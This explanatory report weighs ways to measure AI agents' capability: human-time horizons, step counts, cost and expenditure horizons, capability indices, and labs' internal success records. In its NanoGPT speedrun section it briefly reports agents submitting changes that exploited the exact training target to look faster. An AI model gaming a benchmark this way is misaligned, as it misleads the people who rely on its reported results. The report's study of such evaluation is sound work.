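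To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made at turn 100. Larger models did better with a long but correct history, but a history full of errors still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. The assumption of a constant p in pⁿ therefore fits some models poorly, though it fits these Qwen3 models better.

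Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps that models could do in a single turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

Outside checks can let a system complete many more steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed more than one million steps of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without a mistake. The system divided the puzzle into the smallest possible parts, had several agents solve each part, and chose among their answers by vote. If each answer had a 1% chance of being wrong and errors were independent, a majority of seven would be wrong about once in three million steps. A million-step task would succeed about 71% of the time, while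 a single agent would probably fail within the first few hundred steps.

Voting works less well when all the agents find the same step hard. *LEAD* (2026) finds that in long puzzles errors concentrate on a few hard steps, and that models often can't recover from them. This undermines step counts as a measure of difficulty. If a model gets one step of a 100-step task right half the time and almost never fails the other 99, it has about a 50% chance of completing the task. Adding 100 easy steps barely changes that figure, but pⁿ would predict a fall to 25%.

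### Do steps predict success better than hours?

No published study seems to have clearly tested whether action counts or human hours better predict success on the same tasks. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned public recordings of developers' terminal sessions into 1,530 tasks. They measure a task's complexity by the number of commands in its reference solution, which ranges from a few to more than 50.

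Such recordings would be a poor basis for comparing commands with hours. Most are prepared demonstrations, so their times would leave out much of the thinking that the work first required. The researchers also removed typing errors, failed attempts and redundant commands from the reference solutions. METR's contractors had to work out each solution while being timed, so their hours are a better measure of difficulty.

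METR could run a fairer test with its existing screen recordings of contractors. Counting the commands in each successful attempt would provide both hours and action counts for the same people. An analyst could then add actions per hour to METR's formula and check whether this improves predictions for task families that weren't used to fit it.

Step counts alone can be a poor predictor of success. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) groups tasks by the length of their reference solution. The basic agent succeeded on 33% of short tasks, 12% of medium ones and 26% of long ones. Adding memory and self-reflection raised success to 74% on short tasks and 40% on long ones, but lowered it to 9% on medium ones. The groups probably contain different kinds of task, which step counts don't measure.

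Human time has a similar weakness in computer use. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), 76% of the tasks that take people more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour. One difficulty was closing a moving pop-up window. A person does this in a second with one click, while an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't do it reliably. That step would count as tiny whether it was measured in human time or in actions.

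### What counts as one action?

The simplest approach would be to count the agent's own actions, but agents can take very different numbers of actions to solve the same task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering in unfamiliar projects, reports a median of 33 steps per run for GPT-6 Astra and 160 for Claude Opus 5.5. They scored 63.7 and 67.3. If those scores were success rates, the formula pⁿ, where p is the chance of success at each step and n is the number of steps, would give Astra more than five times as many errors per step, even though it scored nearly as well with about a fifth of the steps. Within each model, the number of steps in a run had almost no correlation with the score.

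The number of actions an agent takes also depends on how well it performs. In a test by Chu and colleagues, one agent had to produce a file in the DjVu document format. It spent 56 rounds building the file's binary structure by hand and never tried the conversion tools already installed on the machine. Counting its actions would make an easy task look long because the agent did it badly. A forecaster also couldn't know the count before an agent had attempted the task.

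Counting human actions avoids that problem, but those actions may follow a route that no agent takes. When agents solved tasks in *TerminalWorld*, their commands had a median overlap of only 21% with the reference solution's. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 96.4% fewer actions than workers on tasks that both completed. At that rate, a task that takes a person 1,000 actions would take an agent about 36. The agents also took 88.3% less time, so each action took them, on average, about three times as long as it took workers.

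The size of a step depends partly on how the software is designed. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on the parts of computer interfaces, warns that one step in the Browser-Use tool can bundle up to four basic actions. A script can bundle thousands. Rein told AXRP that agents took only about 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks but reasoned a great deal before each one. Counting actions would therefore miss much of the difficulty of those tasks.

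The size of a step doesn't matter if every task uses the same size. Ten steps with 99% reliability each are equivalent to one large step with 90.4% reliability, so the prediction for the whole task stays the same. But step counts aren't comparable when a step means a keystroke in one task and an afternoon's analysis in another. Hours provide a common unit. If people always performed the same number of actions per hour, counting hours and counting actions would give identical predictions.

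The weakness of simply counting actions is clearest in repetitive work. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle can take an enormous number of moves, yet a short program can solve it. Human hours can mislead in the same way. GPT-5 did 2,176 steps, each a lookup and an addition, with at least 80% accuracy. If a person took ten seconds per step, the same work would take about six hours, well beyond GPT-5's 50% horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1.

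METR excludes work that people could easily split up and do in parallel, and a step count would need the same rule. The rule would exclude the running total, because several people could each add up part of the list, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. It would still allow some repetitive tasks, such as the Towers of Hanoi, where each move depends on the one before. An analyst could count only the steps that require a new decision, but would then have to judge what is new, much as METR's raters had to judge messiness.

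### Where step counts could help

Counting steps would save METR much of the cost of human baselines, because someone already has to show that each task is solvable, and counting the steps in one working solution takes little extra time. The count would still depend on who wrote the solution, so it would be sensible to compare a few independent solutions per task.

Counting steps also allows partial credit. METR's scoring gives zero both to a model that fails after three of 20 steps and to one that fails after 17. The UK government's AI Security Institute instead counts the steps that models complete in its multi-step scenarios. Under the pⁿ model, the estimated per-step reliability is 30 out of 40, or 75%, if ten runs each fail after three correct steps, and 170 out of 180, or 94%, if they each fail after 17.

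A suite could therefore include tasks far too long for any current model, and scores would still differ between models, which would delay saturation. Partial credit is less informative when one hard step stops every model at the same place. Partial credit can also exaggerate how useful the work is. A company that has moved 90% of its records to a new database and lost track of the rest may be worse off than before it started.

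Actions would be a poor replacement for hours as the main scale for forecasts. Few people could say whether a market analysis takes 200 actions or 20,000, and there is no trend in action counts comparable to METR's series since 2019. Stages that the task's author fixes in advance would be more useful for scoring progress within long tasks, while human hours would still measure the whole task's length.

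## Would cost be a better scale than time?

Cost would be a better scale than time for open-ended problems, where an agent keeps improving its result as it spends more. It also has an advantage over hours and actions for a company choosing between staff and agents, because one figure can cover wages, model fees and the computers that run experiments. But cost would be a worse scale than time for tracking a trend over many years, because AI prices fall and people keep changing how they use AI.

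### When the budget changes the result

A model's success rate can depend on how much computation the evaluator pays for, since more tokens let it reason for longer, check its work and try again. If success levels off early, the evaluator can set a generous spending limit, and the exact amount will have little effect on the result. Kwa and colleagues took this approach, according to Tom Cunningham's survey of capability metrics for METR. If success keeps rising, the same model has a longer time horizon at $1,000 a task than at $10, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

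*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how often this happens. It tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with larger token budgets than usual. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and when the full record of its earlier work became too long, a summary replaced it.

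| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
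| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budget less than doubled. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving by more than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when they reached the limit. So were all ten models tested on a separate set of hacking puzzles with a limit of 50 million tokens.

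The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model couldn't know which one. A user without an answer key would have to choose among the answers. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, although the effect of larger budgets was much the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it didn't.

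A gain of 12 points from a larger budget alone would noticeably lengthen a time horizon. If the slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, raising success from 50% to 62% makes the horizon about 1.8 times as long. If horizons double every four months, that equals about three months of progress.

A fixed budget can also distort comparisons between generations of models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. A low limit would therefore hide more of the newer models' ability and make progress look too slow. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting performance against computation and comparing generations over the same range of budgets. Without their own institute's cap of 2.5 million tokens, though, success rates on one set of tasks were too high to calculate a time horizon.

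### How an expenditure horizon works

A score curve s(x) gives the score that an agent or a person reaches after spending x tokens, hours or dollars. Comparing agents with people requires a common unit, which in practice means dollars. A time horizon uses only one point on each curve: how long a person takes to reach a passing score, and whether the agent reaches that score with one budget.

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that uses the agent's whole curve. If s_A is the agent's curve and s_H is the human one, the expenditure horizon is:

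sup{x ≥ 0: s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

Here "sup" (supremum) means the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. Agents tend to do better at small budgets and people at large ones, so the two curves cross. An agent that never improves on its starting point has a horizon of $0.

Suppose people can make a program faster at a steady cost of $2,500 per 1%, METR's rough figure for one real project. Suppose also that a hypothetical agent improves the program's speed by 2 ln(1 + x/1000) percent after spending x dollars, so its gains come quickly at first and then slow down.

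| Spending | Agent's improvement | Human improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| $4,000 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| $13,300 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| $30,000 | 6.9% | 12.0% |

The curves cross where 2 ln(1 + x/1000) = x/2500, which gives x ≈ 13,300, so the agent's expenditure horizon is about $13,300. A company choosing between the agent and a person gets more from the agent if its budget is below that amount, and more from the person if its budget is above it.

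The company could not escape this limit by repeatedly spending $1,000 on the agent, because later runs would gain less than 1.4%. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent can reach only some of the fruit, and its first run picks most of that, leaving little for the second. Past spending on the agent therefore reduces what it can still add, while past human work affects people and agents about equally.

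A company would save the most by switching from the agent to people before the crossing, when the agent has spent $4,000. Until then, each extra dollar buys more from the agent than from a person. At $4,000, the agent has gained 3.2%, which would have cost about $8,050 in human work, so the company has saved about $4,050. METR considers this saving closer to the agent's economic value, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

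Cunningham's survey for METR covers several other ways to reduce the curves to one number. Applied to the same invented agent, they give very different-looking results:

| Measure | Result for the invented agent | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget of $1,000 | 1.4% | The agent keeps improving at higher budgets |
| Cost of a fixed 3% improvement | about $3,500 | The agent never reaches 3% |
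| Human cost of matching the agent's $1,000 result | about $3,500 | Nobody has measured enough of the human curve |
| Human cost divided by agent cost, for a 3% improvement | 2.2 | The ratio changes with the target |

The third measure extends the time horizon to problems with continuous scores. At $150 an hour, $3,500 is about 23 hours of human work. Each run gives more information than a pass or fail would, so an evaluator needs fewer runs to tell two models apart. But the measure still depends on the choice of a $1,000 budget.

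### The NanoGPT study

METR tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest suits the method because progress has been fairly regular and anyone can check a new record cheaply.

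METR first had to estimate what human progress cost. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours and improved the training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every recent record from the code and discussion, which gave ten hours per 1%. Because the model's estimates were too low for the six known records, METR multiplied all of its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

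This figure could easily be too low. It leaves out earlier research that contributors borrowed from, and one contributor estimated that he spent around 500 hours on background thinking and discussion for 18 records, or about 28 hours per record. Adding those hours would more than double the average of 24 hours per record in the interviews. But the cost of each 1% improvement stayed stable while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so a straight line is a reasonable description of human progress over that range.

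METR then had six AI models work on their own, starting from record 78, which was set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model fees and computing, with access to 32 graphics processors. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster only through luck. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times.

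When METR did this, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked highest, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5, with an improvement of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. One or two human contributions bring gains of this size.

The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to merge into the project, though those ideas accounted for only 50 to 60% of the speedup. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". Some rejected changes exploited the exact target, for example by stopping parts of the training just before the model being trained reached it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the early results underwhelming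 but noted that newer models could produce different results.

Experiments made up roughly 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, probably because the agents had constant access to expensive computers and used them inefficiently. METR doubts that a cheaper setup would change the horizons much. Most of the agents' curves rise early and then nearly flatten, so shifting them left to reflect lower costs barely changes where they meet the human line.

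The assumed cost of human progress makes a much larger difference:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Dividing each horizon by the assumed human cost gives the agent's improvement where the curves cross. Opus 4.8's improvement is 0.12% in the first row, 1.32% in the second and 1.44% in the third. The improvement hardly changes between the last two rows, so nearly all of the increase in the horizon comes from the assumed price of human work. The $14,400 figure is also above the budget for a run, so it presumably relies on extending the curve. The ranking of the two models also reverses in the first row. METR's study is good evidence that these agents added little on their own to a heavily optimised program, but the dollar amounts could be several times too high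 or too low.

In earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 reproduced later improvements from its training data, which made it look better than it was. Starting from a recent record avoids this problem, but by then other AI agents had contributed to the program, leaving fewer improvements for new agents to find. METR also could not establish whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on the contest.

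Much of AI research would be harder to measure this way. Testing a new method for training the largest models can cost millions of dollars, and progress on some problems comes in rare breakthroughs, which would make both curves jagged. Measuring a time horizon only requires knowing whether an attempt succeeded, so time horizons cover many ordinary jobs that have no continuous score.

### When the curves never cross

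The expenditure horizon has no finite value if the agent outperforms people at every budget. If an agent could deliver each 1% for $1,000 while people needed $2,500, its curve would always stay above theirs. METR notes that agents with this advantage throughout frontier AI research would meet many definitions of automated AI research. The measure would therefore stop working at about the point forecasters most want to predict.

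The ratio of human cost to agent cost would still work, and in this example it is 2.5 at every level of improvement. The ratio could keep rising after agents overtook people.

When the cost curves for agents and people have similar slopes, a small change in either can move the point where they cross by a large amount. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement almost for free and then needs $2,600 for each further 1%, while people need $2,500 for every 1%. The curves cross at $65,000, which is the agent's horizon. If the agent's cost for each further 1% falls by about 2%, to $2,550, the horizon almost doubles, to $127,500. A measurement error of the same size would have the same effect.

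People who work with an agent may also do better than either alone. The NanoGPT results do not rule out a large benefit of this kind, because METR measured agents only when they worked by themselves. If a team of people and agents beats people at every budget, its expenditure horizon is infinite too. Ideally, METR would run experiments comparing people with and without AI help, but these are difficult to organise.

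### Rating tasks by human and AI cost together

Another proposal would keep the basic method of time horizons but measure each task by its cost, counting both human labour and AI. A job that takes a programmer ten hours at $150 an hour and $300 in model fees would be rated at $1,800. An evaluator would then estimate the task cost at which a new model, working alone, succeeds half the time.

Measuring cost would let the people who set the baseline use AI as they normally do, which would ease the shortage of people willing to do long tasks. It would also handle teamwork. When several people divide up a two-week project and review each other's results, it is unclear whose hours should count, but their wages and model fees can be added up. Wages also partly reflect skill, since an hour of a specialist's time usually costs more and achieves more than an hour of a beginner's.

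The main difficulty is that a task's cost falls as AI improves, even though the task stays the same. Suppose that in the second year, better agents cut the programmer's time from ten hours to two, with $400 in fees, and the job's cost falls from $1,800 to $700. Without a correction, a model that completes the job that year would seem to have a shorter horizon than one that completed it the year before.

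Adjusting for the price of tokens would not be enough, because people use AI differently once it improves. In the example, they spend more on AI and much less on labour. A more promising solution is to keep dated baskets of tasks, such as one costed in the second quarter of 2026 and another in the first quarter of 2027. Each basket would keep its original costs, and a new model could attempt both. Evaluators could link the baskets by costing some tasks for both. In the example, a horizon of $700 on the 2027 scale would correspond to $1,800 on the 2026 scale. A long series would need many such links, though, and errors could build up from one to the next.

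Using cost could also make the reasoning circular. A task may be cheap because today's agents already do nearly all of it, in which case its cost would predict their success only because it already reflects that success. It would be little help in predicting which harder tasks agents will manage next. Measuring how long humans take without AI avoids this problem.

In SWE-Lancer, the payments for freelance jobs did not predict which ones models could do, which is another reason to be cautious about using cost as a scale. A client might pay $1,000 for an easy repair because a shop's website is down, and $200 for a difficult one that isn't urgent. Payments can also reflect bargaining and local wages.

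This is weaker evidence against combined cost than it appears. The payment for a job is its price, whereas the proposal would record the labour and computation used to do it. The urgent repair would count as one hour's work even if the client paid for ten. But differences in wages would still add noise, and nobody seems to have shown that combined cost predicts success better than hours do. Evaluators could test this on tasks with both measurements, as long as they used older agents to calculate the costs and newer ones to test the predictions.

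Of the four tests for a measure of task size, combined cost does best on ease of measurement and worst on having a stable trend. We do not yet know whether it is sufficient. Managers would find dollars as easy to understand as hours, but they would have to remember which year's dollars and which year's AI a figure referred to. METR has not switched its main scale, and the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues still used time horizons.

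### Did higher spending buy longer horizons?

Toby Ord's analysis of AI costs raises the possibility that evaluators spent more on each new model, in which case part of the growth in time horizons could reflect larger budgets instead of better models. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, provides some reassurance: it estimates that the AI runs cost only about 3% of what human labour would.

Both could be right, because spending per task can grow without any change in AI's cost relative to people. If human work costs $150 an hour and AI costs a constant 3% of that, an AI run would cost $9 on a two-hour task and $72 on a 16-hour task. Spending would rise eightfold, but so would the cost of the human work, so AI would be no less affordable as a substitute for labour.

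Ord's concern would be much more serious if the agent's cost as a percentage of a person's were rising. Suppose it started at 3% and doubled each time the horizon doubled. After five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months each, it would reach 96%, and the agent would cost about as much as a person. The trend in relative cost therefore matters more to the dispute than the present level, although from 3% it could rise a lot before agents cost as much as people.

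Experiments with large budgets suggest that spending alone can't explain the progress. McFadyen and colleagues compared generations of models at the same token budgets and found that newer models solved more tasks, including harder ones, and usually solved them more reliably. Gains in efficiency were less consistent. In METR's NanoGPT study, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no real improvements even with budgets of up to $10,000, while newer models found some. These results come from different tasks than the ones used to measure METR's time horizons, and they don't show how much of the growth in time horizons came from spending.

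The cost of a run is also less than the cost of a completed task. At its 50% horizon, a model needs two runs on average for each success, if the runs are independent, so if each run costs 3% of what a human would, each success costs 6%. If a person must also check each run, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task, the total rises to (3% + 10%)/0.5 = 26%, most of it for the person's time. In practice, models often fail the same task repeatedly, so some tasks would cost far more and the model would never complete others.

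Spending inside AI companies is much higher than 3% would suggest. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. By comparison, an eight-hour day of human work at METR's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200. OpenAI's researchers probably cost more than that, and the company probably pays less than list price for its own computing.

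If agents did useful work at 3% of human cost, spending $2,400 a day per researcher would buy the equivalent of 533 hours of human labour, or about 67 additional people. The median researcher would trade only 40% of the team's staff for the agents, which suggests a far smaller benefit. Either some of the money goes on failed attempts and on work that nobody would have paid a person to do, or agents cost well over 3% as much as people when they do research. Redwood's estimate is therefore a poor guide to what AI labour costs in a real research team, even if accurate for METR's tasks.

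METR could make its time horizons more informative by setting the AI's budget for each task at a fixed share of the human cost. A horizon at 10% of human cost would still be in hours, and a second one at 100% would show how much extra spending lengthens the horizon. A 40-hour task costs $6,000 in human labour, so six runs on each of 30 such tasks could cost up to $108,000 at the 10% level and $1.08 million at the 100% level.

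## Could capability indices or records of real work take its place?

A capability index combines the results of many existing benchmarks into one score per model. It could fill many of the gaps in METR's chart, but it has no natural unit. Companies' records of real work show how often AI agents succeed at the jobs employees give them. These records come closer to what forecasters want to know, but outsiders can rarely check them. Neither approach requires anyone to time people on each task.

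### How an index joins benchmarks

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is an item response model that treats a whole benchmark as one item. Epoch estimates the difficulties, capabilities and slopes together from the models' scores.

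Few models are tested on every benchmark, so the method links benchmarks through the models they share. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 50% on the old benchmark, which gives it a capability of 0. Model Y scores 88%, which gives it a capability of 2, because σ(2) ≈ 0.88. Y also scores 27% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3, one unit above Y's capability. Model Z is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 73%, which gives it a capability of 4. This places Z four units above X, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

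If the new benchmark's slope were 0.5, the same scores would put its difficulty at 4 and Z's capability at 6. Y's results alone can't show which slope is right. If a second model were tested on both benchmarks, the gap between its score and Y's on the new one would indicate the slope. Epoch fits the whole table of results at once.

An index has several practical advantages. Epoch can use scores that already exist, so it can cover models that METR skipped. When models saturate one benchmark, a harder one can take over, as long as some models have scores on both. An index can also cover more subjects than a suite of software tasks. When METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm, Marcus pointed out that Mythos was not far off the ECI trend.

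Time horizons inferred from an index can be fragile, though. In February 2026, one forecaster predicted several time horizons from a version of ECI with extra benchmarks, and adding data for a single new model, Gemini 3.1, changed the results substantially.

METR may be adopting an index too. Kinniment and colleagues describe in an appendix how they model MCI, which may stand for "METR capability index", by analogy with ECI. An index would suit METR's newer work because some of its open-ended tasks have no reliable estimate of how long they take humans. METR could use all its tasks to place models on one scale, and report a horizon in hours only where it had good human times.

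### The same picture on two axes

ECI rises in a fairly straight line, while time horizons curve upward ever more steeply on an ordinary axis. This difference largely disappears when horizons are plotted on a logarithmic axis. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a steady gain of 15 points a year would mean three doublings a year, or an eightfold rise in the horizon.

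The two scales resemble each other because both measure ability through the same S-shaped curve. METR's formula uses log h, the logarithm of a model's time horizon, where Epoch's uses C_m, the model's capability score. Choosing between them doesn't settle whether AI progress is steady or explosive, because that depends on which axis has units of equal size. Critics argued in 2026 that neither axis does.

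Doubling a model's time horizon does not mean doubling its capability. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 720 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, the few months between those two models would have brought more progress than all earlier AI research combined. A logarithmic scale avoids that absurd result, but it treats equal ratios of human time as equal steps in capability. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, which shows that equal ratios can require very different amounts of improvement.

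ECI gets its units from the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. Those steps are equal only because of the choice of curve. Under the cumulative normal curve, another S-shaped curve common in test theory, the second step would be roughly a quarter smaller than the first. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models. ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking, so its chart would look much the same if it showed ranks.

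Unequal units matter most when someone claims that progress has sped up. Suppose an index rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next. The pace of progress has doubled only if each new point represents as much added capability as each old one. If it represents half as much, the pace hasn't changed.

The same doubt applies to the apparent speed-up of 2024. It may be real, but its appearance in both ECI and time horizons is weaker evidence than some forecasters took it to be, because the two measures could share an error. They cover many of the same models and rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. People also design tests to separate current models from their near successors, so the tests change along with the models. In the example above, halving the new benchmark's slope moved Z from 4 to 6 without changing any scores. If the benchmarks that became important in 2024 don't follow a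 logistic curve, Epoch's fit could stretch the scale from that point on, and a similar change in METR's tasks would bend its chart the same way.

An index can be useful for some purposes even if its units aren't equal. IQ scores help to predict school results, although nobody can show that the difference in intelligence between 85 and 100 is the same as between 130 and 145. ECI could similarly help to predict which jobs a model can do. But researchers would need to check any conversion from ECI scores to hours regularly against new time-horizon measurements.

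### What companies' records show

In September 2026, OpenAI published data on how often coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them from January to July. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose across the groups.

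These successes aren't equivalent to successes on METR's tasks, where the model works alone. A human intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

In November, OpenAI updated the series with estimates for agents working on their own:

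| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's August to October rates for broader categories as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. On a logistic curve with a slope of about 0.5 per doubling, the gap between 79% and 25% would equal almost five doublings of task length. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, but a single horizon for "AI research" would clearly hide large differences between kinds of work.

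According to Naam, Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, but the chart covers only one period. He estimates that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes.

### Is real work falling behind the trend?

Naam puts the equivalent figure for OpenAI at 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. The 80% horizons that forecasters infer from ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

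Much of the difference in level may come from whose time is counted. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the project, adjusting for the five- to 18-fold difference in time between METR's contractors and maintainers would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 1.8- and 6.6-fold. Naam acknowledges that METR expected a gap of up to tenfold. Messier work could plausibly explain the rest. The comparison also depends on how ECI points are converted into hours.

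If the gap stays constant and horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months, and a 6.6-fold gap is a delay of about 11. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is widening, citing the growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October, which was far slower than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

OpenAI's success rates for longer tasks are consistent with both slow and fast growth. The table below shows the results of applying METR's formula to the four rates in the previous table. It assumes task lengths of 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

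| Assumed slope | Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each month | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Separate for each month | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Same in both months | 50% | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| Same in both months | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The 80% horizon hardly moves with separate slopes, as Naam describes, but grows about as fast as METR's latest trend with a shared slope. Four success rates are too few to show which result is right. OpenAI's data on shorter tasks are better evidence for the 80% horizon, and Naam's estimate probably relies on them. But his conclusion about growth is much less well supported than his conclusion that horizons at work are short.

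The tasks also change over time. OpenAI reports that its researchers are giving agents longer and more high-level work. If the two-hour tasks of October were harder than those of March, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. Researchers may also hold back tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the success rates too high in every period. A fixed task suite avoids both problems. OpenAI also changed its method between the September and November reports, so comparisons should stay within one report.

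### From successful tasks to faster work

Success rates don't show how much faster people work with AI, a quantity researchers call uplift. METR tried to measure uplift directly in early 2025 by letting experienced open-source developers use AI on a random half of their tasks. The developers took about 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

METR changed the experiment's design in February 2026 because many developers had become unwilling to do some of their work without AI, as the experiment requires. Some declined to take part, and others withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks where it makes no difference, the experiment will show no uplift.

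Surveys are easier to run, but METR gives them little weight. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. It cited the sample size, the coarse questions, their framing and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. METR has also surveyed 349 technical workers. A sample of that size limits random error on a yes-or-no question to about five percentage points, but it can't correct for any tendency of respondents to overrate their own speed.

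METR has also tried to infer uplift from records of work. Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using the coding agent Claude Code to set an upper limit on their productivity gains. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note for METR, *Because 8 ≈ e²*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies an individual uplift above 2, based on the natural logarithm of 8, which is just over 2. The estimate is well below eightfold partly because the extra code is usually worth less than the code people would have written anyway.

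Even if AI makes individual workers much faster, it may speed up their company only modestly. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 54% as long, which is a speed-up of 1.85 times. Most of that time then goes to the unchanged half.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR combined an index with internal records when it studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and figures for spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews and wrote a roughly 100-page report, according to the newsletter thezvi.

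METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

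METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI itself, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for about 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these polls very little weight because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't carry over to the whole company.

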